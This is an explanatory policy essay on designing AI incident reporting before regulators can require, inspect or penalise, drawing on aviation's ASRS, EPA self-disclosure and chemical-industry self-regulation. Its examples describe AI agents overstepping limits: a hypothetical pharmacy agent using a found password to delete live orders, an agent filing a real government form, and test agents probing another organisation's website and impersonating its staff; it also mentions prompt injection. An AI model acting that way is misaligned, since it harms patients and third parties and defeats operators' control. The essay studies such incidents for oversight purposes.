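# AI incident reporting before enforcement powers exist

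## What counts as an incident, and which powers a reporting system can lack

An AI incident reporting system collects accounts of AI failures from the people and companies that know about them, so that others can act on what they learn. Civil aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and the drug industry have long run similar systems. The case for one in AI starts with the limits of pre-release testing. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that real use may produce failures that developers' tests did not anticipate. The organisation that receives, stores and analyses the reports is called the host body, and it may be a regulator, another government office, a university or a charity.

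Incident reporting systems are new for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted a legal duty to report, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. Much of the public record comes from databases such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, and a monitor that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, builds from news stories. Wei and Heim found that such independent databases lack support from industry and government and often lack the detail needed for safety work.

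A designer who wants better incident reports may well have to start without a regulator's powers. Aviation and nuclear power have the longest record of getting people to report incidents, but both industries already had regulators with legal powers when their trusted reporting schemes began, so their lessons need adjusting before they apply to AI.

### Hazard, near miss and incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure caused harm or crossed a boundary set for the system. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm.

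In an invented case, a hospital pharmacy uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to clear duplicate orders from a practice copy of its ordering system. The staff have told the agent to stay inside the practice copy, but it can read a file that contains the password for the live system. That access is the hazard, and it may go unnoticed for months.

One night the practice copy fails to load. The agent finds the password and prepares to log in to the live system, but a technician who happens to be watching stops it before it connects. A week later the practice copy fails again, and nobody is watching. The agent logs in and deletes forty live orders, two wards run out of an antibiotic, and a patient's treatment starts a day late. The first night was a near miss and the second was an incident. Safety engineers want to hear about both because the only difference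 between them was the technician's presence.

Others draw these lines differently. After more than 18 months of discussion, the OECD's experts settled on a definition that requires actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's account of that work, calls anything that "could plausibly lead" to such harm an "AI hazard", a term that covers both the password file and the technician's lucky night. Wei and Heim use finer categories. They add a stage, the "situation", for a hazard once the outside conditions it depends on are present (here, the night the practice copy fails), and they count near misses as incidents. The AI Incident Database also admits "near harm" events.

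Older safety regimes mostly count events that harm nobody. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that the US transport safety board also treats some harmless malfunctions as reportable. AI laws differ on this point. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm that has already happened, while California's includes some events that only raise the risk of harm. Anyone comparing totals from two sources therefore has to check first whether both count events that caused no harm.

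### AI as target, AI as source

The same deletion could have resulted from an attack. Suppose an outsider had hidden an instruction in a supplier's email, and the agent had read it and followed it, wiping the orders. The patient would have waited just as long, but the hospital's security team would have gone looking for an intruder.

In May 2026, two staff members of NIST, the US standards agency, proposed terms that mark this difference. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) calls one category "AI under attack". It covers theft of a model, corruption of its training data, and prompt injection, which means hidden instructions like those in the supplier's email. The other category, "misuse or malfunction", covers harm that comes from the AI, such as when a criminal uses it to help build a weapon, or when it invents facts or fails while running critical infrastructure. The distinction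 matters in practice because NIST could update its existing guidance on responding to cyberattacks to cover attacks on AI, whereas misuse and malfunction needed their own recommendations.

The two working definitions treated near misses differently. An attack qualified once it "imminently" put a system in jeopardy, but a malfunction qualified only if it had "caused harm". Under that wording, the pharmacy's near miss would not have counted, because the agent acted alone, but it would have counted if an intruder had been behind it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin sent that November, keeps the distinction and adds "unintended actions" to the second category.

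By then the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST had defined those actions more exactly in voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) defines an "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for advanced AI. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that defeat limits the operator set to confine the task or keep humans in charge. It need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company. The agencies mention agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without permission. A control near-miss stops short of a control incident but carries a "reasonably foreseeable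 or imminent risk" of one.

The agencies treat an attacker's order as an instruction, so the word "uninstructed" rules out prompt injections and deliberately planted backdoors as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition still leaves room for argument, because the limits may be "implicit", which lets an operator point to an unwritten rule, and the actions must be "significant", for which the agencies have not yet set a severity scale. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies the definition to a real case similar to the pharmacy agent's, in which an Anthropic model could not load a practice form during a test and filed the real one on a live government website.

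Applied to variants of the pharmacy case, the OECD's terms and the federal ones part company in several places.

| What happens | OECD terms | Federal control terms |
|---|---|---|
| The technician stops the agent before it reaches the live system | Hazard | Control near-miss |
| The agent enters the live system and changes nothing | Hazard | Control incident, if the action is significant |
| The agent deletes orders and treatment is delayed | Incident | Control incident |
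| An outsider's hidden instruction makes the agent delete them | Incident | Not primarily a control incident |
| A pharmacist tells the agent to delete them by mistake | Incident | Neither, since the agent had an instruction |

A host body that adopted only the federal definition would miss the pharmacist's mistake, even though the patient suffers the same delay. If it adopted only the OECD's definition of an incident, it would miss the agent that entered a live system without doing damage.

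### Four powers that can be missing

"Enforcement authority" is a single phrase for several legal powers, and it helps to take them apart.

Unless a government has the power to require reports, the company that sold the pharmacy its agent can keep the deletion to itself without breaking any reporting rule.

The power to inspect lets officials read logs and question engineers whether or not the company has reported anything. They can check whether a report is complete and find events that nobody reported. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a work on adapting aviation's safety models to cybersecurity, identifies discovery as the first challenge for any board that would investigate cyber incidents, because companies that fear liability keep them quiet.

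The power to penalise puts a price on silence or on the failure itself. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* cites the pilot's certificate: authorities can revoke it, and that gives pilots a strong reason to comply with reporting rules. (It gives more weight still to the lives at stake in an accident, the pilot's own among them. Software engineers rarely face that.)

The last power is the power to order a fix. Officials who hold it can make the vendor lock away the password or switch the agent off at every other hospital that uses it. A host body without this power may know exactly what is wrong but can only try to persuade the vendor to fix it.

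These powers depend on one another. Let *C* be what a report costs a company in legal fees, bad press and lawsuits, *F* the fine for staying silent, and *p* the chance that officials find out. A company that thought only of money would report when *p* × *F* is greater than *C*. With a fine of $1 million and a 2 per cent chance of discovery, silence has an expected cost of $20,000, and plenty of companies would pay that to avoid a damaging story. Legislators can raise *F*, but raising *p* requires inspectors or employees willing to talk. Companies also have other motives for reporting, and a voluntary system depends on them.

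"Before enforcement authority exists" can therefore describe different positions. A university database has none of the four powers. A ministry may have a statute that requires reports but no inspectors to check them. Another regulator may be able to fine a company for a late report but not order a repair. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries on their arrangements, assesses an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and coverage of near misses separately, so a country can have the channel without the duty or the coverage. Wei and Heim list four things that a recipient can do with a report: share it with other institutions, disclose it to the public, audit the company or take regulatory action. A host body with no enforcement authority can still do useful work through the first two, provided the terms on which it took the report allow them.

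### Three ways to ask for a report

Reporters face one of three arrangements, depending on which powers the system has. Under voluntary reporting, no law requires anyone to report. Wei and Heim count at least eight such programmes at the US Federal Aviation Administration, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and other staff. The October guidance also belongs in this category, since notifying the government is one of its ten voluntary practices.

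A second arrangement is a duty to report with no penalty for failing to do so. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that AI developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. Hoefer describes the demand but mentions no punishment for ignoring it. Such a duty is weak but probably still useful. An engineer who wants to report can cite it to a reluctant manager, and a company that hid an event will look worse if the event becomes public.

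The third arrangement is a duty with penalties. It requires the most work from the host body, which must decide which events fall under the duty, notice when a report is missing, and prove the case. Both of the last two arrangements are ordinarily called mandatory reporting, so a system described as "mandatory" may or may not penalize a company that fails to report.

A country can combine arrangements, for instance by requiring reports of the most serious events and accepting voluntary reports of everything else. The scope of mandatory reporting is disputed. Sidhu and colleagues contrast the EU's approach, which covers only serious incidents, with proposals to require reports of every incident and near miss. The wider requirement would catch harms that seem trivial individually but become severe in aggregate, though it would also create more work for companies and for the officials who read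 the reports.

### What the report is for

Cybersecurity shows the risk of collecting reports before deciding how to use them. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites a US government tally of 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements, 13 separate forms, 10 websites, and only three agencies that accept another's form. Healey argues that attempts to harmonise these rules will fail until governments know which decisions the reports should inform, because those decisions determine the reporting deadline and the questions asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework Global Edition* (2023) similarly notes that spotting trends, warning other organisations and responding to an attack each require a different amount of detail. In AI, the purpose of reports is still unsettled, and Sidhu and colleagues put it first among the unsolved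 problems of reporting.

Four purposes recur, and the pharmacy would write a different document for each.

An emergency warning needs to reach other hospitals with the same agent within hours. It needs to give the product's name and version, what the agent did and how to switch it off. It can be useful even if it is wrong about the cause.

Learning from an incident takes weeks. Investigators want the full logs, the reason the password was readable, what the engineers had assumed, and above all what happened on the earlier night when the technician stepped in. Much of this was never written down, so investigators depend on people being willing to tell them.

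Holding someone accountable requires evidence of who knew what and when, in a form that a regulator or court will accept. If the vendor had heard about the password problem from another customer in the spring, that may matter more than anything in the logs.

Statistics require only a few facts from each report, but every report must include the same ones, and there must be a fixed rule for counting incidents. That rule is hard to write. Forty deleted orders, two wards and one patient could count as one incident or several, and the same fault might occur at thirty hospitals in a week. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that both the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database sometimes combine separate events into one ongoing story, which makes it difficult to count incidents accurately.

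A single report has trouble doing all this, first because of timing. If the deadline is short enough for the report to serve as a warning, the report is due before anyone understands the cause. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) advises against deadlines that leave no room for thorough analysis. The Forum is an industry body whose members would have to meet those deadlines, but the difficulty is real. Staged reports partly solve it. Under the European Commission's draft template, the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and a final report gives the definitive cause.

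Staging does not ease the conflict between learning and accountability. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value exactly those details. Wei and Heim report that few systems pursue both goals in practice. If a voluntary scheme sends its reports straight to an agency that can impose fines, those with the most to disclose have the strongest reason not to report. Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may be necessary, such as a voluntary channel for learning and a public complaints channel that can prompt an audit. But each extra channel brings AI reporting closer to the tangle of forms that Healey describes, and the Forum warns that a scheme for sharing safety information can accidentally trigger legal reporting duties.

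The choice is a little easier for a host body with no enforcement authority. Because it cannot punish anyone, it gives up little by leaving accountability to others and designing its forms for warning and learning. Its reporters will still want to know whether a court could obtain what they write.

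## Deciding whether to collect reports before anyone can be penalised

A government that cannot yet penalise anyone for failing to report AI incidents can wait until it has that power, or it can ask for reports now and use the ones it receives. Researchers at Stanford University make the fullest argument for starting now, which grew out of their doubts about AI regulation in general.

### Evidence before rules

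In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine four popular US proposals: requiring AI developers to disclose facts about their models, register them, obtain a licence or submit to audits. They argue that such proposals often suffer from "regulatory mismatch", meaning that companies could obey the rule without reducing the harm that prompted it.

Legislators need to know whether a harm comes from the thing that a proposed rule would control. Guha and colleagues give a cautionary example from biology. After a scientist-entrepreneur announced in 2010 that his company had produced a life form with a computer, Congress held a hearing and commentators worried that amateurs would build viruses at home. A later study by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, found that most amateurs were still learning the basics. There was similar alarm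 in 2023 after a report that chatbots had given students pointers towards starting a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, so licensing chatbots might have done little to reduce the danger. Models have become far more capable since then, so this comparison can't tell us how dangerous current ones are.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose using incident reporting, which they call by the medical term "adverse event reporting", to distinguish real harms from speculative worries. They argue that officials cannot easily do this without a standard method of tracking what AI does once people are using it. Developers know more but can keep it to themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned publicly in 2023 that AI could help people make biological weapons, but the internal studies behind the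 warning remained private. Officials are also short of money. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Anthropic secured $4 billion from Amazon alone. Licensing and auditing need staff and expertise from the start, whereas a reporting system relies on other people to send in information.

Collecting reports also commits a government to very little. The reports may reveal a gap in the law or show that an existing agency can handle the problem. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US regulators for medicines, road vehicles and consumer protection already have enforcement powers that cover unsafe or deceptive products containing AI. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the same researchers, adds that a government can build a reporting system in stages without creating a new agency. The brief warns against repeating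 the experience of social media, where no law required platforms to report harms systematically and policymakers saw little of the trouble until it had become a crisis.

Neither work recommends relying on goodwill alone, though. The brief says that closing the information gap takes more than asking companies to "do better", and Gailmard and colleagues want a narrow legal duty to report the most severe events, with voluntary reporting for the rest. A host body without enforcement powers can build only the voluntary part, which they intended for less severe events.

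### Who reports when nobody has to

Experience with pollution suggests what the voluntary half might collect. Under a policy that dates from 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds its own violation through regular audits, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and meets several other conditions. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented those totals as a success.

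*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed in the policy's early years with those that the EPA found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the disclosed violations, but only 17.0 per cent of those that the EPA found. The telephone company GTE alone disclosed 511 failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines that the EPA would normally have charged, before any discount, also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious. An official who had seen only the disclosures would have concluded that most violations in American industry were failures to report or keep records.

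This is a serious problem for the evidence-first argument. If companies volunteer their minor failures and hide the major ones, a regulator who treats the reports as a fair sample may write rules for the wrong problem, or decide that no rules are needed. The bias matters less when reports are used to warn others. In the pharmacy case, a single report about the readable password would help every hospital that used the same agent, even if other vendors didn't report their own faults.

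Critics also fear that a weak scheme will delay a strong one, because companies can cite the weak one whenever a legislator proposes a legal duty. Gailmard and colleagues describe technology firms pushing for self-regulation and lobbying against enforceable limits. It is harder to establish whether voluntary schemes delay laws, because nobody can observe what legislators would have passed without them.

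Private inspection and testing have sometimes come before government regulation. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that insurers funded the inspection of ships through Lloyd's Register decades before governments regulated them. Fire insurers likewise funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices, and US workplace law later drew on its work. But insurers can refuse to cover a ship, while the AI Incident Database has no similar leverage over anyone. After eight years, its founder wrote that efforts to gather AI safety data were probably at an impasse unless companies brought their legal and engineering departments closer together.

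### A model of the choice

The earlier comparison of a fine with the cost of reporting left out everything except money owed to the government. A fuller version lets a company gain something by reporting and lose something besides a fine if outsiders expose its silence. Let

- *B* be what the company gains from reporting,
- *C* what reporting costs it,
- *q* the chance that outsiders discover the event anyway,
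- *F* the fine for having stayed silent, and
- *R* the damage to its reputation if they expose it.

The company nets *B* − *C* if it reports. If it stays silent, it can expect to lose *q*(*F* + *R*). It therefore does better by reporting when

*B* + *q*(*F* + *R*) > *C*.

Discovery may come through a journalist, a customer or a former employee as well as an official, so *q* can be above zero even where there are no inspectors.

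Suppose reporting an incident would bring a company $0.5 million in goodwill and useful advice but cost it $5 million. If it stays silent, it faces no fine, but it sees a 10 per cent chance of exposure, which would do $20 million of damage. The benefit of reporting, in millions of dollars, is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. That is half the cost, so the company stays silent.

| Change to the example | *B* + *q*(*F* + *R*) | *C* | Better choice |
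|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.5 | 5 | Silence |
| A fine of 1 for silence | 2.6 | 5 | Silence |
| Cost of reporting cut to 2 | 2.5 | 2 | Report |
| Chance of discovery raised to 0.3 | 6.5 | 5 | Report |

As in the earlier comparison, a fine has little effect when discovery is unlikely. It would have to exceed $25 million to change the decision by itself. Even without a fine, a chance of discovery above 22.5 per cent would change the decision.

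A host body without powers can try to raise *q*, mostly by making it easier for people to talk. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) found that after the US workplace safety agency issued a press release, tips from employees rose by about 15 per cent at nearby facilities in the same industry, and by more if the release mentioned the agency's whistleblowing programme. If *q* rose in the same proportion, the illustrative company's total would go from 2.5 to 2.8, which is still too little. Unlike a host body without powers, the agency could also send inspectors after a tip.

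Sometimes *q* is already high. In October 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task, and the agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they probed for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts, though no regulator required them to. Neely says each did so because it was certain the other would. With *q* close to 1, the illustrative company's total would be about 20.5, and even a very expensive report would be worth filing. Neely is inferring the motive, and both organisations also stood to gain a reputation for openness. Still, an incident that crosses from one organisation into another is harder to conceal.

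Raising *B* is difficult because safety information helps everyone. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists what developers can do with one another's reports, such as revising their emergency plans or their checks on customers. A company can do this without filing any reports of its own. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's *AI Incident Reporting* (2026), an advocacy paper that calls for mandatory reporting, treats this free riding as one reason voluntary disclosure fails. A host body could share its findings only with companies that contribute, but then a hospital might miss a warning because its vendor had refused to join.

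The model is also limited by its assumption that the company already knows what happened. Pfaff and Sanchirico say firms may audit themselves less often, or less earnestly, because an audit produces documents that a court can demand and employees who can testify about the findings. An AI developer could likewise decide not to keep detailed logs of what its agents do. A heavier fine for hiding known incidents would give it more reason not to keep those logs, unless the law also required them.

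### Immunity from what?

A common proposal is to offer immunity to companies that report. This is a form of safe harbour, a promise that a report made in good faith will not bring specified legal consequences on the reporter. In the model, immunity reduces *C*, but only by the amount of the penalty it removes.

Suppose the illustrative company's cost of 5 consists of 3 for lawsuits, 1.5 for bad press and lost customers, and 0.5 for lawyers' and engineers' time. No regulator can fine it for the failure, so a promise of immunity from regulators would leave *C* at 5 and the company still would not report. Keeping the report away from plaintiffs might reduce *C* to 2, but a host body usually cannot promise that without a change in the law. Immunity did lower the cost of reporting for pilots, because the aviation regulator could already take action against them.

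A promise not to use reports to punish the companies that file them has some value where an older law applies. A carmaker whose driving software fails, for instance, already answers to the road safety regulator. The promise may also have value if companies expect penalties later and believe it will last until then. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, might pay attention to a promise that officials will never use its current reports to punish it under a future law. A host body that cannot bind its successors would struggle to make that promise credible.

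### The chemical industry's promise

The best-known test of voluntary commitments without penalties comes from chemical manufacturing. Public opinion of the industry fell during the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme with more than 100 management practices for its members to adopt. Members assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association, with no outside check required. When King and Lenox examined the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

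King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which US law requires plants to report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated what each plant would normally emit given its size and line of business. A plant that emitted more than the estimate counted as dirtier than its peers. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

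Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as one would expect of firms with more reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were also more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That stricter test could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left after 1990, so the study gives good reason to doubt that the programme helped its members improve, but weaker reason to think that it slowed them down.

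Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after 1990, mainly among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined. They also suggest that members may have looked dirtier because they measured their emissions more carefully, a possibility that matters for incident reporting.

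King and Lenox describe how membership could become a "smoke screen". If outsiders cannot tell which members are making an effort, a poor performer can join for the reputation and change nothing. In the reporting model, the credit a company earns by signing up does not encourage it to report, because it keeps that credit whether or not it reports. Membership may even weaken the incentive to report, if it reduces the damage *R* when a hidden incident comes out. A host body would do better to praise companies for useful reports than to publish a list of companies that have pledged to send them.

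King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". They contrast Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, with the nuclear industry, where a regulator backed the pressure operators put on one another. Responsible Care later changed. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited their study with a direct role in improving the programme. A weak scheme can therefore grow stronger, but this one took more than a decade, and the researchers who exposed its weakness depended on emissions data that companies were legally required to supply.

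### Confessing in the shadow of an inspector

The EPA's self-disclosure policy is closer to incident reporting than Responsible Care was, because companies had to admit to particular failures rather than keep a general promise. In their working paper *Turning Themselves In*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which facilities came forward under the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if the EPA had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

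This pattern fits the model, because a recent inspection makes discovery seem more likely and the EPA could impose fines for violations it discovered. Short and Toffel also found some evidence that state laws granting immunity encouraged disclosure, which fits the argument that immunity has value when a penalty exists. They found no evidence that laws keeping audit documents out of court did the same. This gives less reason to expect that a legal shield alone will produce reports, including in the illustrative case above, although it doesn't show that such laws have no effect.

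*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines what companies did after committing to police themselves. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had also scrutinised these firms less, which the improvement suggests was reasonable. An earlier version, Toffel and Short (2008), found strong evidence of such effects only among facilities with clean records. A voluntary report may therefore be a decent sign that a company is careful, if the company already had a clean record. The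 lighter scrutiny was also a reward that only an agency with inspectors could offer.

### How far the comparison reaches

The public tends to judge AI developers as a group, as it does chemical companies, so one company's accident can damage all of them, and each has some interest in the others' safety. There are also far fewer frontier developers than the 1,500 firms in King and Lenox's study. Because they are few, large and visible, they should find it easier to notice who is not contributing, and each has more to lose from a scandal.

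Other differences make it harder to collect reports about AI. A chemical plant emits measurable substances every year, and the law specified which ones plants had to count. AI incidents are irregular, and two companies may disagree about whether the same event counts as an incident. The companies in the EPA studies were admitting that they had broken existing rules, whereas a developer whose agent escapes its limits may have broken none. If so, the developer has one less reason to stay silent, but it also doesn't face the threat of enforcement that prompted many of the disclosures to the EPA.

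These studies support collecting reports early for warning and learning, where even a partial set helps. They do not support treating a low number of voluntary reports as a sign of safety, or accepting a voluntary scheme in exchange for postponing a legal duty.

The chance that outsiders will discover an incident also varies greatly within a single AI company. A user who gets dangerous advice from a public chatbot can post a screenshot. But if an agent gets around its restrictions during an internal test, perhaps a dozen employees know, and any logs may never leave the company. A host body that relies on goodwill can therefore expect to hear least about incidents inside the laboratories, where it has no other way of finding out.

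## Getting individuals to report: what aviation did

Airline cockpits once posed much the same problem as AI laboratories. When a crew misread an instruction and no accident followed, they were often the only people who knew, and they had reason to keep quiet. Many crews now report their mistakes to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which receives more than 100,000 voluntary reports a year. NASA runs the system with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can fine pilots and suspend their licences.

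### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators also criticised the approach chart, which showed the altitude limits poorly.

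They learned that a United Airlines crew had misread the same instruction six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, the company quickly warned its own crews, but other airlines heard nothing. Nobody outside the company was collecting such reports. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces ASRS to this lack of sharing between airlines.

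The FAA started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to discipline anyone who reported an incident promptly, or anyone else involved, unless the case included a crime, an accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. The programme failed. Most aviation organisations opposed it, and a promise of leniency from the agency that imposed the penalties did not win them over. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces the distrust to an earlier study of near collisions, for which the FAA had asked the aviation community to help collect information. Participants came to believe that the agency had withheld the data from them and had manipulated or omitted some of it.

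The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA already employed researchers who studied human error in flying, and it had no power to punish a pilot. The FAA also sought the backing of the main associations of pilots, controllers and aircraft owners. They agreed to recommend the scheme to their members after some changes, including keeping airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database.

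NASA began accepting reports on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 in the first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). In that time, NASA sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards and received replies to 108 of them. In 70 cases, somebody was already acting on the problem.

The waiver of discipline hardly changed between the two programmes, so the new recipient of reports probably made a large difference. It can't be given all the credit, because the associations' support and the removal of airline names began at the same time.

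Charles Billings, the NASA doctor who designed ASRS, later told medical safety researchers that NASA had one month to design the system and present it to the interested parties. Because the head of the FAA had asked for the scheme, Billings assumed that the FAA wanted it. Nobody had consulted the agency's staff, including the large divisions that enforced the rules, and for two decades some of them responded to ASRS's findings with delay, inaction or ridicule. Billings called the failure to consult them the worst mistake of his 40-year career. A host body for AI reports that starts before any enforcement agency exists has no enforcement staff to alienate, but enforcers who arrive later won't have agreed to its promises.

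### From the reporter's desk to the public database

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom*. Accascina was flying a private plane in California when another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message. The controller had said to "remain clear" of the busy airspace ahead, but Accascina understood that the plane was cleared to enter and flew through a corner of it. Nothing came of the mistake, and Accascina reported it to NASA.

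Anyone involved in aviation can file a report. The form has boxes for the aircraft, weather and place, followed by a blank space for describing what happened. In the 1976 version, NASA also asked reporters to use this space to say why they thought it had happened and how to prevent a repeat. An identification strip across the top has the reporter's name, address and telephone number.

Two analysts read each report within a few days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers, because Billings insisted that the people reading reports need as much expertise as the people writing them. They first look for accidents and crimes, which the scheme does not cover. NASA forwards those reports to the accident investigators or the Justice Department with the reporter's name still attached, and tells the reporter it has done so. The analysts also pick out urgent hazards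 and match reports from different people about the same event.

If a report is unclear, an analyst telephones the reporter. Eisenbraun notes that in 1979 about 16 per cent of reports needed a call, and analysts reached roughly 70 per cent of those reporters. Analysts may not call anyone else to check the story. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that NASA's mandate forbids it and that the system could not afford investigations anyway.

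NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, keeping no copy. Analysts delete the names of people and companies from the report, make details such as the date and time less specific, and eventually destroy the original. A report to ASRS is therefore confidential at first, when only NASA knows who wrote it, and later anonymous even to NASA. After returning the strip, NASA can't ask the reporter follow-up questions, but it also has no name to hand over if someone demands it.

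ASRS sends out alerts about urgent hazards. About two years after the system opened, the captain of a Lockheed 1011 reported having to move the controls as far as they would go to keep the aircraft from rolling over after take-off from Los Angeles. Two panels on one wing had been sticking up since the plane left the ramp. The crew could not see them from the cockpit, and no instrument showed their position. Within 24 hours, NASA's staff telephoned the people who needed to know, without naming the crew. Three similar reports arrived later.

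ASRS cannot order anyone to act on an alert. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes a 2023 notice about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport then promised to repaint and enlarge an "X" on a closed piece of pavement and move it nearer the runway. Other recipients have replied that they already knew about the problem reported to them. NASA sent 36 alerts in February 2026 and has sent more than 8,150 since the system began.

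Analysts code selected reports in detail and put them, without names, in a database that anyone can search. They also print extracts in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*. When reports were filed on paper, each reporter received a copy of the newsletter with the returned strip, a letter of thanks and two blank forms. Reynard thought this feedback was necessary in practice because most people would stop reporting if they saw nothing come of it.

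### What the reporter gets in return

People who file reports receive two separate promises, which lawyers call use immunity and transactional immunity. Under the first, the FAA will not use a report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against anybody, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Under the second, if the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension on a pilot who produces the stamped strip and meets certain conditions. The second promise would have applied if radar had shown Accascina's plane inside the zone and the FAA had opened a case.

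FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) set out generous initial terms for the scheme, and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979) narrowed most of them. Hooey's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021) gives the current wording.

| | April 1976 | July 1979 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who escapes the penalty | Everyone involved in the reported incident | Only a person who files | Only a person who files |
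| Deadline | 5 days after the incident, or 15 for the full report if a short notice arrives within 5 | 10 days after the violation | 10 days after the violation, or after the person knew or should have known of it |
| Conduct covered | Anything short of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Inadvertent violations only | Inadvertent violations only |
| Past record | No condition | No violation found since the programme began | No violation found in the previous 5 years |
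| Excluded altogether | Crimes and accidents | Crimes, accidents and acts that show a lack of qualification or competence | As in 1979 |

The FAA may record a violation even when it waives the penalty, and under the five-year rule that record counts against the pilot. People can send NASA as many reports as they like, but someone who has used the waiver once may have to wait five years to use it again.

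The changes of 1979 followed a public fight. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, announced a plan to end what he called "blanket immunity", which the agency believed was stopping it from enforcing its rules. Under the 1976 terms, one pilot's letter to NASA could protect even another pilot who had never reported anything. The aviation associations were furious, and the president of one told Congress that removing immunity would be "a return to ignorance". The July rules were a compromise. They also strengthened pilots' protection by turning the FAA's promise not to use the reports into a binding regulation.

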